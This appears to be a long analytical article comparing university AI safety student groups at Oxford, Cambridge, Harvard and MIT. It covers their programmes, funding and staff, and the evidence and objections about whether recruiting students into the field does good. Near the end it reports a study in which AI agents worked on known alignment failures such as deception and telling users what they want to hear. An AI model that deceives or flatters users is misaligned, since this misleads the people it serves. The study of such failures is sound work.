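In 2025, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative held technical roundtables every Monday, where researchers already in the field discussed new work over dinner. Students could work on projects together on Thursday evenings in the Computer Science department. The introductory course in early 2025 lasted six weeks, and participants met in groups of five to eight and did all the reading during the sessions. According to the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's *OAISI AI Safety Fellowship HT25*, participants had to be accepted again to continue to the second half, when they specialised in technical work or governance. CAISH's Fast Track similarly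 narrowed its intake partway through.

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI)'s best-known programme is probably ARBOx, a free two-week bootcamp that teaches a shortened version of ARENA. OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) announced the first round for January 2025. The fourth ran from 28 June to 10 July 2026. OAISI based the syllabus partly on CaMLAB, a similar programme that was probably one of CAISH's early bootcamps.

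In the fourth round, participants were to build a small language model from scratch, learn interpretability techniques and replicate recent research. They had lectures in the morning and programmed in pairs in the afternoon, with help from teaching assistants. Two full-time weeks come to about 80 hours, almost three times as many as UBC's evening sessions. Holding the course outside term therefore avoids much of the difficulty student groups have with technical training.

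ARBOx accepts people from outside Oxford and gives them accommodation. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) reported that far more applicants met the technical requirements than it had places for, but did not say how many applied. Former participants have gone on to MATS, Anthropic and Redwood Research, among others. OAISI considered a second stream in 2026 for people interested in communication, grantmaking or starting organisations, but dropped it.

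The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) advertised for its first employee in June 2025. Its job advert, *Operations Manager*, offered £30,000 to £40,000 for a full-time job covering finances, events and outreach, under the direction of the student committee. By February 2026 the group had a programme manager, who may have been that first hire under another title. The group's page *Meet OAISI’s Executive Committee* lists a master's student as president.

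The funding for this is harder to trace. Good Ventures lists two Open Philanthropy grants to OAISI totalling £23,575 (about $30,520) for access to a shared office. That is less than a year's pay at the lowest advertised salary, and ARBOx participants also need accommodation and lunches, so OAISI must have other income. Kairos is a plausible source, but the funder and the amount are unknown.

The office is probably Trajan House, where the group held its main programme, the bootcamp, in 2026. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Trajan House current goals and updates*, CEA has run the building since August 2025. The group began outside effective altruism, but CEA is the movement's best-known support organisation.

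### How the four groups differ

CAISH hires people to lead it. Oxford's group is led by students, who hired someone to help them. Students also run the groups at Harvard and MIT, where CBAI does some of the work that needs paid staff, such as finding workshop venues and inviting guests.

The former Oxford leader's experience supports hiring someone for routine work. Other students gladly took on projects they cared about and did them very well, but nobody wanted to put up posters, set up rooms or answer the university's emails. The leader felt awkward giving these jobs to fellow students and ended up doing many of them. The leader also struggled to find a successor, because the group had recruited people who wanted to do research, and most of them were neither good at organising nor interested in it.

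Paid leaders also leave, as happened at CAISH in its first year. Students have friends on relevant courses, which the Harvard and MIT organisers considered important to their recruitment. A student committee with one employee, as at Oxford, keeps those contacts and makes somebody responsible for the dull work. It costs less than CAISH's arrangement, though the employee may have to train a new committee every year.

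The difference in intake arises partly because programmes are divided among organisations differently. AISST and MAIA mainly serve the Boston area, but CBAI's fellowship offers housing to people from elsewhere, as MARS and ARBOx do. CAISH runs both its local courses and MARS under one name. A fair comparison would therefore be between CAISH and Meridian together and AISST, MAIA and CBAI together.

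Sharing a sponsor lets the Harvard and MIT groups share workshops and avoid teaching the same policy course twice, but a problem at CBAI could interrupt both groups. CBAI's assets at the end of 2024 would have covered a little over a year of spending, so it had some time to recover from a lost grant. OAISI has not disclosed any such shared sponsor. Its desks cost far less than Harvard's office lease, but it depends on another organisation's building and has less control over the space.

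| | CAISH | AISST (Harvard) | MAIA (MIT) | OAISI (Oxford) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | September 2022 | Spring 2022, as the Harvard AI Safety Team | 2022 | Summer 2024; earlier group from January 2022 |
| Legal host | Meridian Impact CIC | CBAI | CBAI; also a recognised MIT club | Unknown |
| Paid staff | Equivalent of two full-time in early 2025; current number unknown | Unknown; CBAI has paid staff | Unknown; CBAI has paid staff | A programme manager in February 2026; total unknown |
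| Known funding | Probably £298,384, plus help from Meridian | $701,678, plus a share of $1.56 million in joint grants | $612,470, plus a share of the same joint grants | £23,575 for office access; other income unknown |
| Who may join | Mostly local people for courses; international applicants for MARS | Mainly Harvard students; some others on courses | Boston-area students and researchers | Mainly Oxford students; anyone can apply to ARBOx |
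| Main programme | MARS | Technical and policy fellowships | AI Safety Fundamentals fellowship | ARBOx |
| Published results | Names of conferences and employers; no totals | Over 24 papers and governance works in summer 2024 | 43 papers by members and alumni | Names of later employers and programmes; no totals |

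## Does recruiting students into AI safety do good?

The usual case for student groups rests on the multiplier effect, as Bergal (2026) calls it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds projects to bring people into the field. Suppose someone can use a little time either to do safety work or to persuade an equally talented friend to spend the rest of their career on it. If the friend agrees, the persuader has almost doubled their own lifetime contribution.

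The argument depends on how good the persuader's own work would have been and on how easily people can be persuaded. Bergal mostly defends the claim that people are easy to persuade, and thinks that easy-to-run programmes reliably change people's careers. Bergal also concludes that many recent hires at safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining organisations that recruit and train others. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that people capable of this should strongly consider it, but did not know how many people are capable of it.

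Recruiting cannot multiply everyone's impact at once because, as *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game* points out, if everybody recruited, nobody would do the research. The field is a long way from that. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowships.

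80,000 Hours applies the argument to BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people. Nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. If the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's seven staff produced the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10% is only an illustration, and 1% would give about ten careers. The figure of 1,000 is also surprisingly high, given that the whole field had an estimated 1,100 full-time workers in 2025. Either the field has grown very quickly since then or 80,000 Hours is counting more kinds of job than that estimate did.

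### What the funder's surveys measured

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, surveyed people in the field in 2020 and 2023 about what had influenced their careers. In 2020, it asked them to list anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, and then to choose the four most important. They made 867 choices, so at least 217 people answered. About 38% of the choices were particular people, organisations, pieces of writing or meeting places, a category that included student groups. The others ranged from "EA community" to "supportive family". Respondents also rated 34 influences on a scale from hindering them a lot to helping them a lot, so they could report harm.

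Bergal reports that 60% of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey put a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding among their top four influences. University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and effective altruism conferences (12%). 80,000 Hours also reports that "over 60%" of people named a specific field-building project, but this figure apparently comes from the same survey, so it should not count as a second finding.

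The 25% figure includes effective altruism clubs. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when few AI safety groups existed, so most of the 82 people probably had those clubs in mind. Bergal thinks newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

The surveys cannot show how much difference a programme made compared with what its participants would have done without it. Open Philanthropy surveyed people who already worked in the field or seemed likely to, so it missed students who took a course and lost interest. The result would have been the same whether the 82 people came from groups with 800 members or 8,000. Respondents also had to explain their careers from memory. The 2020 survey included a question about whether something else would have had a similar effect, but respondents could only guess at the answer.

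The funder also had an interest in the answers. In 2020 it chose respondents it expected to do a lot of good and could see who had written what, so it advised readers to mostly ignore its own high ranking. Bergal similarly warns that some of the 2023 respondents came through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and that being questioned by Coefficient Giving may have reminded people of the projects it pays for.

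Bergal also collected personal accounts, and acknowledges choosing them partly for their success. They show how much a group's effect can vary. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, thinks that without Harvard's group he would have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do. Catherine Brewer, now at Coefficient Giving, thinks that having people around in Oxford who already cared about AI safety may have made her interested about six months earlier, which then led to a summer fellowship. Both could have named a university group in a survey, but if a group's only effect is to start a 40-year career six months early, the gain is one-eightieth of what the multiplier argument assumes.

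A group with too many good applicants could get better evidence by choosing among the borderline ones at random, then comparing the careers of the borderline applicants it accepted and rejected. Harvard's courses have turned away about half their applicants, so a few years of random selection there might be informative. The comparison would underestimate the effect if many rejected students took a similar course online.

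### A cost estimate from 2023

In July 2023, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* used a model built for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, to compare student programmes with paying researchers directly. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems harder to fool with hostile inputs).

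The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and those who do would spend 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one because of the programme. The programme therefore adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student. That is 11.6 for all ten, or 58 research years per million dollars.

The full model adjusts this for the participants' ability, the relevance of their topics, their productivity at each age and their chance of leaving AI. It also discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay, so work done ten years from now is worth about a tenth as much as the same work done today.

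In the model, a group like those at Harvard, MIT and Stanford produces 50 research years for $350,000, or about 140 per million dollars. Paying an exceptional scientist to spend one year on a highly relevant topic produces 170 per million, and supporting an equally exceptional PhD student for five years produces 35. Among the student programmes, stipends for undergraduate research produce the most, at 340 per million.

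The modellers described their assumptions as "first-pass guesses", many of them made after a moment's thought. They calculated that switching between two plausible views about which research topics matter could change the result a thousandfold. With that much uncertainty, the difference between 140 and 170 is meaningless. The estimate also assumes an expensive group with many PhD students, so it is little help in judging a club that spends a few thousand dollars a year on books and food.

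### Do the groups teach a narrow view of AI risk?

The Washington Post story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023 was mainly about wealthy donors recruiting students at elite universities, but it also quoted critics of the movement. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said "the conversation is just hijacked". Gebru and other AI ethics researchers argued that attention to hypothetical disasters drowned out calls to address existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage.

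Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, attributed the movement's influence to social structures for exchanging ideas. Students could get free books, travel and leadership roles as well as reading lists. Paul Edwards, who helped start a Stanford course on human extinction, noticed that the movement's online forums worked like peer review, with writers revising their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the posts were, but thought they lacked the precision of expert review.

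Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that present harms deserved a robust response, but that both they and the more extreme risks stemmed from AI systems not behaving as their makers intend. In a longer reply, Open Philanthropy compared this to climate change, where concern about future sea levels does not distract people from today's bad weather. It also said that under 5% of the nearly $500 million it had spent on AI over eight years, or less than $25 million, had gone to student activities.

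This is a reasonable answer to Gebru, at least for research, since the same technical work may help with both kinds of harm. It does not answer Edwards's point about expert review. Stanford's student group had planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because its founder worried about the field's reputation. A group that does this loses some of the people best able to find mistakes in its reading list. Other groups have sought out faculty, including Georgia Tech's, which recruited professors as mentors and ran an AI crisis simulation for faculty and staff.

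Ahmed later developed the criticism with colleagues in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a university group out of interest in ethics, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI), and ends up building language models at a technology company. They studied the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

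There is also some quantitative evidence that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that about 83% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Ethics researchers collaborated within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did, so student recruitment into AI safety can hardly explain all of the separation. The study left out preprints and forum posts, where many students first publish.

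Some people inside the field have the same worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported in late 2025 that academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability often reinvented existing methods because they ignored mainstream venues. David Krueger, a former Cambridge researcher who has spoken to CAISH's members, had earlier asked people outside academia why they did not publish in those venues. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, defended not publishing there because it is faster, since even the fastest conferences take about three months.

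Drexler, a longtime writer on advanced technology, thinks the field has been too quick to assume that any sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal with a will to survive. But people in the field disagree with each other more than this suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer expected. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that insularity was among the mistakes those experts mentioned most often.

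Opening up has a downside too. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement might drop extinction risk in favour of whatever issues attract many people. UBC's group had a small version of this problem with its broad definition of AI safety.

There is fairly good evidence that the field is insular. But the claim that student groups make their members more narrow-minded is still a judgement, because neither Ahmed's study nor the analysis of papers followed students during their time in a group.

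### Do graduates end up helping AI companies race?

Training in machine learning is useful both for making AI safer and for making it more powerful, which is known as capabilities work. Many group members go on to companies that do both, and this was partly deliberate. According to the Anchorage Daily News, when Open Philanthropy began to prioritise AI risk in 2016, it set out to build a supply of young people who would join leading companies and push for change from inside.

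A reader of Bergal's post asked how many recruits end up in capabilities work. Another cited MATS, the full-time research fellowship, whose survey of former fellows found 78% working on alignment, including 29% independently, and 1.4% working on capabilities. A commenter from MATS said that data following careers over time showed a less favourable ratio, with eight former fellows employed in safety for every one in capabilities. The student groups at Cambridge, Harvard, MIT and Oxford name some of their former members' employers, but do not publish a comparable breakdown.

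Even a poor ratio could be acceptable on one view, because there are far fewer safety researchers to begin with. The reader who cited the survey imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme added 500 people to each group, capabilities researchers would outnumber safety researchers by seven to one instead of ten to one. But the extra capabilities researchers would also speed up AI, and the example doesn't show whether the extra safety researchers would make up for that. Another reader objected that some alignment research also speeds up AI, by making today's systems more useful without solving the harder problem of controlling much more capable ones.

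The harshest comment was that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counts as a result of earlier recruitment, recruitment has probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who blames the movement for those companies should also credit it with the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. Bergal thinks that without that effort, the world would have faced the same risks with less preparation. Bergal also expects recruitment to speed up AI much less in future, since the industry now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere.

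That last point is persuasive when applied to a student club, whose members are a tiny part of the industry's potential workforce. The argument about the past is much harder to settle, because it depends on how AI would have developed without the movement.

### Are there enough mentors and jobs?

AI safety is expected to have 2,000 research fellows in 2026, almost twice its estimated full-time workforce in 2025. Many of the fellowships are part-time or introductory, but the field would still have to grow very quickly to employ most of the fellows. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reported that MATS had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

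80,000 Hours replies that employers still struggle to hire. Some vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, but few have the required skills, and those who do often receive several offers. The shortage is worst outside research. IAPS, a policy organisation, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Most of Kairos's Pathfinder fellows have also pursued research, despite their organising experience.

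The figures therefore support the objection for beginners who want to do technical research, but not for organisers and managers. Most student groups prepare people for technical research. A group could respond by giving members more responsibility for running programmes, though the former Oxford leader found that students recruited for research rarely wanted that work.

Groups can also supply some of the mentoring themselves. At the University of Chicago, experienced organisers manage research projects, and outside mentors need to give relatively little time. An organiser there considers a first research project one of the most valuable things the group offers, because first-year students have little chance of getting into SPAR. The Georgia Tech organisers replied that more than 95% of the new undergraduates who asked to do research with them had already had some exposure to research. They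 thought a first published paper on AI safety mattered more than a first research project.

### Will students be ready in time?

In summer 2025, Yixiong and Parv announced that Georgia Tech's group would focus more on graduate students, partly because its organisers thought dangerous AI might arrive soon. They estimated that a good first-year undergraduate would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only had to change their research focus. They also described graduate students as "less flaky". The group would advertise less to undergraduates and spend more time on university leaders, professors and local politicians.

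However, in the same post the organisers recommended that other groups recruit first-year undergraduates, who are still deciding what to do and can help run the group for longer.

The University of Chicago organiser disagreed about the emphasis. A first research project there might save a student about a year, but going from beginner to a job at a good research organisation would still take at least three years, which is too slow if AI transforms the world within two or three. The organiser argued that groups should plan as if at least five years remain before then, because they can make the most difference in that case. Students most worried that it will happen sooner tend to drop out of university anyway, as three had at Chicago. The organiser also admitted to thinking an early transformation much less likely than most other organisers do, and suspected that this had influenced the argument.

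Bergal is more optimistic about speed, having seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. This is compatible with the slower estimates, because Bergal was describing the quickest recruits and the other organisers were describing a typical path. The 2023 cost model somewhat supports Georgia Tech's change of plan. When its makers discounted later research very steeply, as someone expecting advanced AI soon would, the student group ranked first among the student programmes because its PhD students would start producing research soonest.

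More recent evidence raises the possibility that AI will do some of the work before students are ready to do it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known problems, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed and tested ways to train a small model, and built on each other's results.

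For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On three of those seven problems, no human idea improved the model's overall safety score without damaging its general abilities. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not help.

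Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. And people had chosen the problems and the tests, a task that is harder when nobody knows how to measure success.

Still, a first-year student recruited in autumn 2026 would not have two and a half years' experience until 2029. Groups that mainly teach members to improve scores on existing tests are preparing them for work that agents already do well. The agents cost about $4 an hour in computing charges, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Choosing which problems to study and checking the agents' work look like safer skills to teach.

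One of Bergal's readers, who expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, guessed that half of new entrants might never catch up with AI in research ability. Another replied that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the situation, which requires less research skill. How much time is left is a matter of judgement, but the case for training undergraduates in routine technical research is weaker than it was in 2022.

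### Dependence on one funder

Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees include student groups, MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours, so a student can go from a first reading group to a research fellowship entirely within programmes the team funds. If the team misjudges which ideas or people are promising, there may be few other funders to correct the mistake. Many student groups could hardly have operated without Coefficient Giving's money, although student activities were a small part of its AI budget in 2023. Its decision to stop paying undergraduate organisers affected groups at many universities at once.

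The same funder is also connected to much of the evidence about whether recruitment works. It ran both career surveys, and Bergal commented on drafts of 80,000 Hours' article. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which has still criticised the field's "tight circle" of donors. Edwards shared in more than $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy grants at Stanford before he criticised the movement in the press. The dependence is well documented, but these examples count against the idea that the money buys agreement. It is harder to know what students and organisers leave unsaid when they hope for a grant or a job.

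80,000 Hours thinks donations could surge if Anthropic goes public, and one of Bergal's readers expects money from Anthropic's staff and investors to make capable people scarcer than funding. New donors would reduce the groups' dependence on Coefficient Giving, but some of them would owe their wealth to Anthropic, which also hires the groups' graduates.
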